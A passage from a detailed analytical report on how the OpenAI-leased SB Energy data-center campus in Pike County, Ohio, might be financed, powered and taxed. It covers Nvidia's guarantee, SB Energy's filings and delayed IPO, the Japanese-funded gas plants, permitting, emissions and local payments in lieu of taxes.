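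Gillespie (2026) reported that the deals would use computing equipment as collateral for new debt, and that Huang had approached only these six firms. Fortune (2026) reported that the money would come largely from third-party investors, which would limit Nvidia's risk. Nvidia says the financial firms will decide independently whether each project's customer, income and equipment are good enough. It also says the $500 billion is neither a single fund nor a commitment to one customer.

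Nvidia may still take some of the risk. In its essay on the platforms, the company says it could offer residual-value support for up to 25% of a project, decided case by case. It hasn't published the terms. If it gave the maximum support to all $500 billion of projects, its exposure would be $125 billion, more than its cap in Ohio.

The platforms might finance the chips for the first few Ohio buildings, but they are less likely to finance all of them. Nvidia designed the platforms partly for leading AI labs and announced them about two weeks after the Journal reported the chip-financing talks. They could also provide outside capital while Nvidia limited its own share of the risk, which would make them easier to defend to its investors than a direct loan. But the full $350 billion would be 70% of the platforms' target, which seems too large a share for a program meant for many customers.

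Neither Nvidia nor OpenAI has said that the platforms will pay for anything in Ohio. The August 10 announcement doesn't mention the campus, and ten days later Futurum listed the possibility as an open question. In early December, it wasn't clear whether the platforms had completed a deal. Four of the six firms are in the group behind SpaceX's lease, but according to Cape Fear Advisors, the filings don't establish whether that lease is part of the program.

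### The SEC's guidance on data-center debt

A regulatory change may make it easier to raise sums this large. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which generally requires a company that packages loans into securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. Lawmakers wanted to discourage lenders from making bad loans and passing all the losses on to investors. In July, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that this requirement doesn't apply to certain data-center debt, according to Hong.

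If all $350 billion of the Ohio hardware were financed through securities covered by the rule, the company arranging them would have to keep 5% of the risk, or $17.5 billion. An exemption would let it sell that part too. Hong argues that the guidance makes it easier for Nvidia to use outside capital instead of carrying the exposure itself. Nvidia could plausibly benefit indirectly, but the obligation normally falls on whoever arranges the securities, which for the August platforms would more likely be one of the financial firms than Nvidia.

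Hong doesn't specify which kinds of debt qualify, so the guidance might cover loans on buildings but not loans on chips. Nobody has publicly connected it with Ohio, where there is no chip debt yet. Even if it applied, investors would still have to judge whether OpenAI would make its payments and how much its GPUs would be worth in the future. They might be warier if the firm selling the debt kept none of the risk.

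## Can SB Energy finance and build the campus?

SB Energy can probably raise enough for the first few buildings, but it has raised only a small part of what the whole campus will cost, and it has never operated a data center. It also has to pay for the buildings before OpenAI has to finance the chips that go in them.

SB Energy disclosed its finances in Form S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. It made the S-1 public on September 1 and amended it later that month and again on November 19.

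### A solar company with data-center contracts

SB Energy began in 2019 as a renewable-energy developer. It officially turned to AI infrastructure only in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a data-center construction and operations firm, according to Latitude Media (2026). In June 2026 it was running about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in California and Texas. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* lists 223 employees.

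It now has tenants for three data-center campuses, none of which is operating yet.

| Campus | Tenant | Computing capacity | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, in Austin, Texas | SoftBank affiliate | 50 megawatts | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | 753 megawatts | Under construction |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | OpenAI | 8,024 megawatts | Contracted, not under construction |

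Ohio accounts for 91% of this capacity and is ten times the size of everything SB Energy is currently building. OpenAI is the tenant for more than 99% of the total. SB Energy's prospectus lists being "substantially dependent on OpenAI" as a risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). This dependence makes it hard to accept what Samuel Kerr of the research firm Mergermarket told Reuters, that SB Energy lets investors benefit from the sector's growth without having to pick AI winners and losers.

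The Austin campus will be SB Energy's first test. *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026) quotes a passage in which SB Energy expects about $2.5 billion in rent there over 15 years. The first payments are due in late 2026. Austin will give SB Energy some operating experience, but at 50 megawatts, the campus has only about a tenth of the capacity of one Ohio building.

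### Revenue, losses and cash

The nine-month and 2025 figures below come from Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the November amendment. The half-year figures come from Reuters.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $213.5 million | $738 million |
| First half of 2026 | $138.7 million | $3.21 billion |
| First nine months of 2026 | $177.1 million | $1.91 billion |

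SB Energy's nine-month loss is smaller than its six-month loss, so it must have made a paper profit in the third quarter. About half of the improvement seems to come from warrants it gave OpenAI, which are rights to buy SB Energy shares. SB Energy has to count the warrants as a debt, as OpenAI did with its investors' convertible interests, so changes in the warrants' estimated value appear as paper gains or losses.

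SB Energy's nine-month loss was $117.3 million, excluding the warrants, share-based pay and other non-cash items. That figure is a better guide to how fast the company is spending cash than the $3.21 billion in most headlines.

SB Energy's revenue may be weakening. The published figures imply about $38 million in the third quarter, less than half the $81 million a year earlier. A fall that large would be surprising for a solar company in summer, so the two periods may not cover the same businesses.

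At the end of September, SB Energy had $997 million in cash it could spend freely and another $1.16 billion reserved for specific purposes. It owed $4.6 billion, including $1.2 billion due within a year. Its unrestricted cash couldn't have covered the $1.2 billion, but developers often replace short-term loans with new ones, so the shortfall needn't mean trouble.

A company's accounts also have to address whether it can meet its obligations for the next year. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SB Energy concluded it can, relying on a parent company's completion guarantee for a project due within twelve months. That project can't be the Ohio campus, which isn't due to open until 2028.

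### What the $430 billion backlog means

SB Energy reports a backlog of $439 billion, of which $430 billion comes from data centers, according to Latitude Media. A backlog is the revenue a company expects from contracts it has signed but not yet carried out. SB Energy has not yet earned this money. It still has to pay for the work and complete it, and its customers still have to pay.

SB Energy's backlog works the same way, except that some of the money isn't due until the early 2050s. To earn it, the company expects to spend about $173 billion on data centers over roughly six years. Interest and operating costs would also come out of the rent.

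Dividing these totals by computing capacity gives a rough estimate for Ohio. After subtracting the rent from Austin, the Ohio leases would bring in about $391 billion over 20 years, an average of $19.5 billion a year. Construction would cost about $157 billion. This assumes that the Texas and Ohio sites have similar costs and that total rent per megawatt is similar in Milam County and Ohio.

On that estimate, the yearly rent would equal almost 40% of OpenAI's current annualized revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI won't owe the full amount until all the buildings are open, which gives it until 2032 to grow, but it will also have to pay for chips.

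The nine buildings that Nvidia is backing would cost about $83 billion to construct, less than the $105 billion cap on the guarantee. Power and transmission costs, which the guarantee also covers, could explain the difference.

### What could end the leases

OpenAI signed 17 leases for the Ohio campus, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026). That matches the number of planned buildings, which SB Energy is due to deliver in phases from 2028 through 2032. Separate leases should make it easier to finance and build the campus in stages.

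The leases give OpenAI termination rights and other remedies tied to milestones, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That suggests OpenAI can't leave whenever it chooses, but SB Energy doesn't control everything that could delay a building. For example, the leases include milestones for water connections, and the campus depends on gas plants that SB Energy doesn't expect to own or operate.

If a long delay let OpenAI leave, lenders would lose Nvidia's guarantee as well. The deadlines and the length of any grace periods aren't public, so it's hard to judge how likely this is.

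SB Energy can end leases too, if the required credit support isn't in place by its deadlines. Nvidia has already signed its guarantee for the first nine buildings, so this right matters mainly for the other eight. If Nvidia doesn't extend its guarantee to them, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE. SB Energy therefore doesn't have to build those eight on OpenAI's credit alone.

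It also makes the backlog less certain than a single total suggests. The eight buildings account for 47% of the Ohio capacity, or roughly $184 billion of the estimated rent, and their leases depend on credit support that nobody has yet agreed to provide. Without it, SB Energy might renegotiate before giving up its tenant, but it would probably struggle to borrow for those buildings.

### Paying for construction

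A developer usually starts with equity, which is money from its shareholders. Equity takes the first losses, so lenders want a substantial amount of it. Banks then provide construction loans, which they release in stages as work progresses. Once a building is finished and earning rent, the developer can replace the construction loan with cheaper long-term debt, often by selling bonds to insurers and pension funds.

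SB Energy hadn't decided on its mix of equity and debt for Ohio when it signed the leases, and no construction loan for the campus had become public by early December. The table shows what different mixes would require, using the $157 billion estimate and 20-year loans at an illustrative 7% interest rate.

| Share borrowed | Loans | Equity | Yearly loan payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $110 billion | $47 billion | $10.4 billion |
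| 80% | $126 billion | $31 billion | $11.9 billion |
| 90% | $141 billion | $16 billion | $13.3 billion |

If OpenAI pays on time, its rent of $19.5 billion a year would cover the loan payments in every row, although SB Energy would also have operating costs. The equity is harder to raise. In the year to May, SB Energy raised more than $1.8 billion from SoftBank, OpenAI and the investment firm Ares, according to Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). Nvidia has since invested $1.5 billion. If SB Energy sold $5 billion to $7 billion of shares in its IPO, as bankers reportedly hoped, and received another $1.5 billion from Nvidia, the total would be between $10 billion and $12 billion.

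That is well short of the $31 billion in equity that SB Energy would need if it borrowed 80% of the cost, and the Texas campuses need equity too. But SB Energy doesn't need it all at the start. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio would cost about $16 billion, of which roughly $3 billion would be equity at the same ratio. After those buildings opened, SB Energy could borrow more against them and put the cash into the next ones.

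This approach works only if lenders keep lending. Nvidia's guarantee gives them limited protection while a building is under construction, so they have to judge for themselves whether SB Energy can finish it.

### Who has invested in SB Energy

| Investor | Already paid | Still to come | Other role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $500 million in January, in addition to its earlier investment | Nothing announced | Controls SB Energy; tenant in Austin |
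| OpenAI | $500 million in January | Shares from its warrants | Tenant in Milam County and Ohio |
| Ares | $800 million for preferred shares | Nothing announced | None |
| Nvidia | $1.5 billion in advance for shares | $1.5 billion alongside the IPO | Guarantor and chip supplier in Ohio |

Ares's preferred shares are redeemable, so SB Energy may have to buy them back. That makes them a less permanent source of money than ordinary shares.

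Nvidia's two investments have different terms. For the $1.5 billion it has already paid, Nvidia will receive shares at 90% of the IPO price. Those shares would be worth about $1.67 billion at the IPO price, a paper gain of 11%. Nvidia will pay the full IPO price for another $1.5 billion of shares, but that agreement lapses if the purchase hasn't closed by May 15, 2027. The shares in this second purchase are non-voting, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026), so they won't give Nvidia more say over the company.

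卜 reports in *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑* that Nvidia cut its investment from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. This is probably a misunderstanding. The companies mentioned only $1.5 billion in their August announcement, but SB Energy disclosed both agreements in its filing, which still included them in November.

OpenAI's warrants could be worth far more than the $500 million it invested. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If that price is $10 and the share is trading at $50, the holder can make $40 by using the warrant. If the share falls below $10, the warrant isn't worth using.

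SB Energy gave OpenAI about 4 million warrants, which it valued at $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion at the end of June. The nine-month accounts suggest that their value had fallen to about $4.8 billion by the end of September, assuming that part of the accounts includes no other warrants. About 1.73 million will vest, or become usable, when the IPO closes. The rest will vest only if SB Energy's market value reaches certain levels.

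SB Energy granted the warrants for the Texas deal, though press accounts often mention them alongside the Ohio one. According to w.media, they were part of the package for OpenAI to become the main tenant in Milam County. The dates support this, since OpenAI signed the Texas lease in January and the Ohio leases seven months later.

SB Energy will treat the cost of the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent once the leases begin. If rent per megawatt in Milam County is similar to Ohio's, the Milam County rent would total about $37 billion, and the warrants, at their January value, would be a discount of about 10%.

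The warrants still give OpenAI a reason to want the Ohio project to succeed, because SB Energy is unlikely to reach a high market value without it. OpenAI will probably own a single-digit percentage of SB Energy after the IPO, according to TechRepublic. SB Energy has also agreed to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028.

### The delayed IPO

SB Energy hoped to sell its shares in September. According to 卜, who cites the New York Times, SB Energy's banks couldn't find enough buyers in the intended price range because investors doubted the company was worth $50 billion or more. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and its head of infrastructure, Sachin Katti, joined a call with investors to support the project. The sale still slipped to October, and it may now wait until next year.

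The doubts about the $50 billion price are understandable. It is more than 230 times SB Energy's 2025 revenue, so buyers would be paying almost entirely for data centers that don't exist yet. Axios (2026) calls the company's position "a precarious perch".

Some of the trouble is industry-wide. Yields on some bonds of the cloud company CoreWeave had jumped as investors demanded a higher return for holding them, and the Australian cloud company Firmus withdrew its IPO in October, according to 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026). Holtec, a nuclear company, had shelved its listing, mainly because of uncertainty about data-center construction, according to 卜. SB Energy might therefore get a better price by waiting for the market to recover.

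SB Energy added third-quarter results in its November amendment, which suggests that it still plans to go ahead with the offering, but it hadn't set a price. A delay of a few months wouldn't stop the Ohio project by itself. Even $7 billion would cover less than three months of data-center construction at the average rate SB Energy expects, and the company hasn't reserved the proceeds for Ohio. The bigger danger is that lenders could share investors' doubts.

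A delay past the May deadline would also put Nvidia's second payment at risk. Nvidia could agree to extend the deadline, and probably would if it still wanted the campus built. If SB Energy instead accepted a lower share price to meet the deadline, it would have to sell more of the company to raise the same amount.

### How much could SoftBank help?

SoftBank has strong reasons to keep SB Energy going because it controls the company and is a major investor in OpenAI, which needs the computing capacity. SoftBank could put in more equity or promise lenders that it would cover construction overruns.

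SoftBank's resources are under some pressure, however. Lenders had already made it shrink a planned loan secured on its OpenAI shares. In November it took a $3.7 billion charge to step back from reservations for power equipment, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than seven times what it put into SB Energy in January. SoftBank may simply have reserved too much equipment, but the money is no longer available for Ohio.

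SoftBank would also struggle to help if OpenAI were in trouble. Its OpenAI shares would lose value and become harder to borrow against just as SB Energy lost its main source of rent. SoftBank could probably cover a delay or cost overrun on the first buildings. Providing most of the equity for the whole campus would be much harder, because $31 billion is more than 60 times its January investment.

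### The state of the site

Construction in Ohio had barely begun by late 2026. Satellite images taken between October 27 and November 10 show cleared land near the sites of the first two buildings but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In its S-1, SB Energy warns that there is "no assurance" that its projects will be finished on time "or at all". Companies routinely include such warnings in a prospectus, so the images are better evidence of the project's progress.

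The lack of foundations doesn't mean the project is late. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts sometime in 2028, so SB Energy could have until the end of that year, about 25 months after the latest images. If all 17 buildings are the same size, two would provide 944 megawatts, enough to meet the target. To deliver all 17 by the end of 2032, SB Energy would have to finish an average of three or four a year from 2028 onward, adding about twice as much capacity each year as it now has under construction in Texas.

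## Where will the electricity come from, and who controls it?

SB Energy could earn nothing from a finished building in Pike County if there were no electricity for the computers. The plan would add about 10 gigawatts of new generation, at least 9.2 of it from natural gas. Japan would pay for most of the plants, and the US government would own them jointly with a Japanese state bank. By early December 2026, Ohio's siting board had approved none of the gas plants, and SB Energy was telling investors it had no agreement with any government about funding them.

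### Japan's $33.3 billion

The money for the Ohio gas plants comes from a 2025 trade deal in which Japan committed to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs on its exports. The Commerce Department named the plants among the first investments on February 17, 2026, as the "Portsmouth Powered Land Project", according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. Together they would be the largest gas-fired facility in the country, with about as much capacity as nine traditional nuclear reactors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US’s Largest* (2026). A month later, the plants were one of three energy projects that Japan was backing with more than $100 billion in total, according to E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects*.

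In a March 20 fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2026) puts the Japanese funding at $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. This would be in addition to the roughly $157 billion that the data-center buildings may cost. At a July open house described in Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*, a company official said SB Energy would arrange another 800 megawatts of generation itself. This generation is separate from the first 800 megawatts of data-center demand.

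### Who would own and run the plants?

The planned owner of the power plants is a company held jointly by the Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), the state-owned bank that finances Japanese interests abroad. Cape Fear Advisors takes this structure from SB Energy's S-1. SB Energy is to own the data center buildings, so GovCon Wire's July headline was wrong about them when it called the site a "Federally Owned Ohio Data Center".

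In July, sources told the Wall Street Journal that SB Energy would operate the plants for a fee paid by the US government, according to GovCon Wire. In its S-1, SB Energy names a SoftBank affiliate as the operator and doesn't expect to run the plants itself. Either way, a SoftBank company would collect a fee for running plants that SoftBank hadn't paid to build.

The Journal also reported that the two governments would share the proceeds from selling the power until Japan had recovered its investment, after which the US share would rise to 90%. The reported terms don't cover the split before that point, or whether fuel and operating costs come out before the proceeds are divided.

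How long Japan would wait depends mainly on the price of the electricity. The illustrative table below assumes that the campus draws 8 gigawatts on average, that gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, and that the plants burn 6.6 million British thermal units per megawatt-hour. It also assumes that Japan receives half of the revenue left after fuel costs, and it ignores interest, maintenance and the operator's fee.

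| Price per megawatt-hour | Yearly sales | Left after fuel | Years for Japan to recover $33.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $4.2 billion | $2.4 billion | 28 |
| $80 | $5.6 billion | $3.8 billion | 18 |
| $100 | $7.0 billion | $5.2 billion | 13 |

At $60, Japan would still be waiting for its money when OpenAI's 20-year leases ended. The governments therefore have a reason to want a fairly high price, which OpenAI would ultimately pay, probably on top of its rent. SoftBank's position is less clear because one of its companies would run the plants, an SB Energy affiliate is due to buy electricity for the campus, and SoftBank is also a large investor in OpenAI.

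### Has anyone committed the money?

Official statements differ on how firm the funding is. The Department of Energy refers to "$33.3 billion in Japanese funding" as part of an announced agreement. SB Energy wrote in *Portsmouth Data Center*, the notice it sent to the federal permitting council around June, that the Commerce Department had "awarded funding" for the gas plants under the trade deal.

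SB Energy is much more cautious in its S-1. It writes that the plants are only "expected to be funded", from commitments "subject to political and budgetary processes", and that "no binding or non-binding agreement has been executed" between itself and any governmental entity on the plants' funding, construction, ownership or operation. The S-1 deserves more weight than the permitting notice because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in an S-1.

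JBIC had already decided to fund a natural-gas generation project, according to its *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026), dated May 29. The bank made that decision before the documents for its environmental review were available, on condition that the review would follow. A JBIC screening form describes the project as up to 9.2 gigawatts in and around Pike County.

These accounts can all be true. JBIC could have approved money for the jointly owned company without signing anything with SB Energy, which isn't supposed to own the plants. JBIC could also have approved the money without yet paying it out, which would explain why SB Energy's November amendment still listed the plants as "not yet financed or constructed".

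That amendment does contain a small sign of progress. SB Energy dropped the word "contracted" from the earlier wording, "not yet financed, constructed or contracted". Someone may have signed a contract for equipment, construction or electricity since then, but Cape Fear Advisors, which spotted the change, doesn't identify any such contract.

### Who decides which company gets the power?

As commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick reportedly had a say in who would receive the electricity, which gave the government influence over the choice of tenant. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had each approached Lutnick, but the reports don't establish that any of them made a formal offer.

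Nobody has publicly explained how OpenAI won. It had some clear advantages with the landlord, SB Energy, because it owned part of the company, SoftBank was a major investor in both, and OpenAI had been discussing a lease since at least June. None of this explains why the Commerce Department would have preferred OpenAI, especially when Microsoft and Google could have signed a lease without Nvidia's credit.

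One possible explanation is that OpenAI was willing to lease the whole campus, while the others may have wanted only part of it. Another is that SB Energy chose the tenant and Lutnick didn't object. The August announcement doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI wrote that it was working with the Department of Energy, SB Energy and Nvidia, and didn't mention a competition for the power.

The government's role could also matter if OpenAI later defaulted, because SB Energy would need a new tenant, and that tenant would need the same electricity. If the Commerce Department still had a say in who received it, SB Energy and Nvidia might need the department's approval to lease a building to someone else. A government that wanted the site to go to an American AI company might reject the highest bidder, leaving Nvidia to cover a larger shortfall. The companies haven't published the terms of the campus's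 power purchases, so it isn't clear whether the department will have that right.

### What exists and what is planned

Part of the power will come from the existing grid around the old uranium plant. According to SB Energy's S-1, the transmission lines there have spare capacity "in part because of the retirement" of that plant. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, to rely largely on equipment that the local utility, AEP Ohio, already has.

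Almost everything else still has to be built. The number of buildings in the table is an estimate based on 17 equal buildings, each needing about 590 megawatts of supply, including cooling and losses.

| Part of the supply | Capacity | Buildings it could run | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AEP equipment | 0.8 gigawatts | 1 | In place |
| First gas plant | 1.77 gigawatts | 3 | Before the Ohio Power Siting Board |
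| Second gas plant | 5 gigawatts | 8 | Pre-application on November 16 |
| Third gas plant | About 3.5 gigawatts | 5 or 6 | Appears only in a filing with the grid operator |
| Gas pipeline | Not published | None by itself | No application on file on November 12 |
| 765-kilovolt line | Not published | Depends on available generation | Settlement filed on November 3 |

Existing equipment can deliver electricity but not generate it, so if the first buildings open before the first gas plant, they will have to draw on power stations that already serve other customers. SB Energy plans to have an initial 2 gigawatts of gas power running by the end of 2028, according to Inside Climate News. This is probably the 1.77-gigawatt plant, with its capacity rounded or measured differently.

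The three gas plants total about 10.3 gigawatts, more than the 9.2 in the trade deal. The 800 megawatts that SB Energy promised to arrange itself would explain most of the difference. However, the company that applied to the siting board for the plants is Portsmouth Gas DevCo, and SB Energy doesn't explain in its S-1 how that company relates to the Japanese-funded program.

### The siting board

Large power plants in Ohio need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board. Only the 1.77-gigawatt plant has reached the hearing stage. The board's staff were due to publish their report on it on December 5. A public hearing follows on December 10 at Piketon High School, according to WBEX's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026). The board can decide after another hearing on January 6.

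The board's recent record suggests it will approve the plant. On November 19 it approved two gas plants for other data centers, with a combined capacity of 2.2 gigawatts. One was for a project in the village of Ashville, where sixteen days earlier residents had voted 1,469 to 331 against their council's deal with the developer (Thomas, 2026, *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*). Opposition in Pike County has been much weaker. More than 100 people came to SB Energy's open house in July, and Inside Climate News found no sign of an organized campaign against the project.

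The plants approved in November are an imperfect comparison, because both are smaller and neither will connect to the grid. Their approval brought the total on-site gas capacity that Ohio had permitted for data centers to 3.5 gigawatts. The Pike County plants would add almost three times as much. A new governor also takes office in January, before the board is likely to consider the 5-gigawatt plant.

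### The pipeline and the power line

The missing pipeline application is probably a bigger threat to the schedule than the siting board. The Department of Energy describes the pipeline as interstate, so it needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The review often takes a year or more, and construction can't start until it ends. If the developer applied early in 2027, it might have only the second half of 2028 or so to lay the pipe in time for the first plant. That plant may be able to use gas from existing pipelines, in which case the new one would matter mainly for the later plants.

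The power line is further along. Transmission lines in the United States rarely run at more than 765 kilovolts, and a line at that voltage can carry several gigawatts over long distances with relatively small losses. AEP will build the 765-kilovolt lines, and SB Energy has committed $4.2 billion to the work, according to Rigzone's *AEP, SoftBank Ink Deal with US DOE*. The Department of Energy says the money also pays for four substations, which change the voltage and direct the flow of power. In March, AEP was still starting to plan the route, but by November 3 there was a settlement in the case.

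One of the settlement's conditions concerns a study by PJM, the organization that runs the grid in Ohio and a dozen other states. Such studies test whether the grid could serve new load, or take in power from new plants, without overloading equipment elsewhere. PJM could conclude that the campus needs further upgrades, which would add to the cost and might take years. Cape Fear Advisors lists the study as a condition but doesn't report a result.

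SB Energy also needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which regulates construction that affects streams and wetlands. The company applied on May 27 and was consulting the wildlife service about protected bats. On June 16, the Permitting Council (2026) added the campus to FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates reviews and publishes a timetable for them. FAST-41 may speed up the federal permits, but it has no authority over Ohio's siting board.

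Salley (2026) reports in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* that applications to Ohio's environmental agency in October covered a gas plant and six data-center buildings. If the buildings are standard size, they would need about 3.5 gigawatts, twice what the first gas plant could supply. SB Energy therefore seems to be seeking permission for buildings well before it has a firm source of power for them. That is a reasonable way to save time, provided the company doesn't start construction until it has secured the power.

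### Turbines and SoftBank's $3.7 billion charge

Manufacturers of large gas turbines have so many orders that a buyer may wait years for delivery, so developers pay to reserve a place in the queue. SB Energy has said that it ordered turbines from the American manufacturer GE Vernova and would have them in time for 2028.

It plans to use three turbine models. The smallest, the LM2500, resembles a jet engine and can change its output quickly. The 6F is larger and more efficient. The largest, the 7HA.02, is part of a combined-cycle system, which uses the turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity. A mixture makes sense because the power demand of a large AI cluster can rise and fall sharply.

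On November 10, SoftBank took its $3.7 billion charge for withdrawing from reservations for power equipment. Nine days later, SB Energy still told investors that it had "access to turbine reservations that meet our project timelines". Both could be true if SoftBank had reserved more than it needed, or if it gave up equipment meant for other projects or turbines for the later Ohio plants, which don't need them yet.

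The charge is probably weak evidence about the first plant, since its application was still moving forward and SB Energy had already ordered turbines. It is a worse sign for the other two, because a company that expected to build more than 8 gigawatts of gas plants there within a few years would have good reason to keep its places in the queue rather than pay $3.7 billion to leave it. SoftBank may have expected the jointly owned company to buy the equipment instead, but that company hasn't been financed.

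### What a late power plant would mean for Nvidia's guarantee

Nvidia's guarantee on each building generally takes effect when OpenAI's lease on it begins. The conditions for starting a lease aren't public, but they almost certainly include electricity, since SB Energy is leasing out powered buildings. If SB Energy finished a building before the power arrived, its lenders would have no rent and probably no guarantee to rely on.

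The nine buildings Nvidia is backing need about 5.3 gigawatts and are due to open between 2028 and 2030. Existing equipment and the first gas plant could together supply about 2.6 gigawatts, enough for four of the buildings. The other five have no power source that is close to approval. They depend on the 5-gigawatt plant, which was still in pre-application in mid-November, or on electricity that the new AEP line could bring from elsewhere.

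A delay in getting power would be expensive. SB Energy's total spending plans imply an average cost of about $9.2 billion per building. If it borrowed 80% of that at an illustrative 7%, it would owe about $520 million a year in interest on each finished building without power. For five such buildings, the interest would be $2.6 billion a year, more than all the cash SB Energy had at the end of September, including money reserved for specific purposes. A long enough delay might also let OpenAI end its leases, which have milestones attached.

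Lenders have ways to limit this risk. They could refuse to finance a building until its power plant has permits and funding, or ask SoftBank to cover the interest during a delay. They could also release the money in stages, so that a power delay would leave a half-finished building idle rather than a finished one. These precautions would protect the lenders but slow the campus's construction.

Until a building has power, its lenders depend on two governments, AEP, PJM and a pipeline developer that hasn't applied for a permit. None of these is known to have promised the lenders compensation for a delay.

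### Emissions

The Department of Energy gives no emissions figure in its fact sheet, but the size of the plants allows a rough estimate. An efficient combined-cycle plant emits about 0.35 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If the campus drew 8 gigawatts on average and gas supplied all of it, the plants would emit about 25 million tonnes a year, or roughly half a percent of U.S. carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

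The true figure could be higher, because the small LM2500 turbines burn more gas for the same output and because some methane, a stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, leaks from wells and pipelines. It would be lower if the campus never reached full size or used its computers less intensively. The net effect on the climate also depends on what OpenAI would have done without the Ohio site. Most of the 25 million tonnes would be additional if it would have found cleaner power or built less, but little would change if it would have built the same capacity elsewhere with gas power.

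### Electricity bills

Officials and companies have made several promises to other electricity customers but have published no estimate of how their bills will change. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* promises lower electricity costs across the region, "at no cost to American families". SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, promised in August to generate "an electron for an electron" and to pay for all of the project's transmission, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026).

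The promise on transmission is the most concrete. If AEP Ohio had to recover $4.2 billion from its roughly 1.5 million customers instead, each would pay an average of about $2,800, before interest. Under a special rate for the data center, the project would also have to pay for its power plants and lines whether or not it used them. Transmission lines last for decades, and without that requirement other customers could have to pay for them if the campus closed.

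This promise depends on SB Energy's ability to pay, and the $4.2 billion commitment is more than four times the cash the company could spend freely at the end of September. OpenAI has said it will pay the project's specific energy and infrastructure costs, but concerns about OpenAI's own credit are the reason for Nvidia's guarantee. Once the leases begin, that guarantee may give Ohio customers some indirect protection, because its floor includes transmission costs. If SB Energy runs out of money while AEP is still building the lines, the guarantee won't help, and customers would have to rely on any deposit or other security AEP has asked for.

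The claim that bills will fall is harder to support. SB Energy has promised to make surplus power available to the grid, and more supply tends to lower prices. But the plan matches 10 gigawatts of generation with 10 gigawatts of demand, so there may be little surplus once the campus is full. There could be more in the early years if the power plants opened before the buildings. If the buildings opened first, they would compete with households and businesses for existing supply, and prices could rise.

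Matching generation and demand over a year is also easier than matching them every hour. When a large turbine is down for maintenance, the campus will have to use less electricity or take more from the grid. The Department of Energy says the project will temporarily cut its demand or provide backup power during emergencies. That would help on the few days when the grid is under the most strain, and would be worth more to other customers than the promise of surplus power.

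Household bills could also rise if the plants push up the price of natural gas. On the same assumptions as before, the plants would burn only about 1% of U.S. gas production, but that could raise prices in the region if pipelines there were already close to full. Inside Climate News reported in May that energy analysts doubted whether the plants were viable, partly because gas prices have long swung sharply. Each increase of $1 per million British thermal units would add about $460 million a year to the plants' fuel costs. OpenAI would probably bear most of that under its promise to pay the project's energy costs, but the promise would not cover higher bills for Ohio households that heat with gas.

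## What does Pike County receive, and what does it give up?

Under the current proposed terms, Pike County would give up property tax on every data-center building for 15 years. In return, local governments, schools and a community foundation would receive about $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion if SB Energy built all 17 buildings. If SB Energy signed the agreement but built nothing, it would owe them a little over $120 million.

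These figures come from a term sheet, a summary of the main points of a possible contract, which Pike County officials published. It is dated November 18, and the county commissioners approved it that day. The county's lawyer told the meeting that the term sheet binds nobody and that no money will move until both sides sign a definitive agreement (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). At a public comment session on November 24, the lawyer again told residents that "nothing has been decided" (Salley, 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*). No final agreement had become public by early December.

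It isn't clear how much of the proposal SB Energy has accepted. The county labels one item, yearly payments to the new Pike 2040 Foundation, as "for discussion purposes only", which suggests that SB Energy has provisionally agreed to at least some of the others.

### Payments in lieu of taxes

A payment in lieu of taxes, or PILOT, is a negotiated sum that a property owner pays instead of the ordinary tax bill. The owner usually pays less than it would in taxes, and the local government gets income that doesn't depend on yearly valuations.

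Each building in Pike County would be fully exempt from property tax for 15 years. SB Energy would pay about $5.41 million a year for each building in operation, and another $120 million early. The county's total of $1.5 billion is correct:

17 buildings × $5.41 million × 15 years = $1.38 billion

$1.38 billion + $120 million = $1.5 billion

SB Energy would owe the $120 million even if no building ever opened. It would pay $10 million within five business days of signing and the rest in three installments, one each September from 2027 to 2029. The payments in lieu of taxes (PILOT) would be split among the county, two townships, two school districts, a career center and a mental-health board, in proportion to current tax rates.

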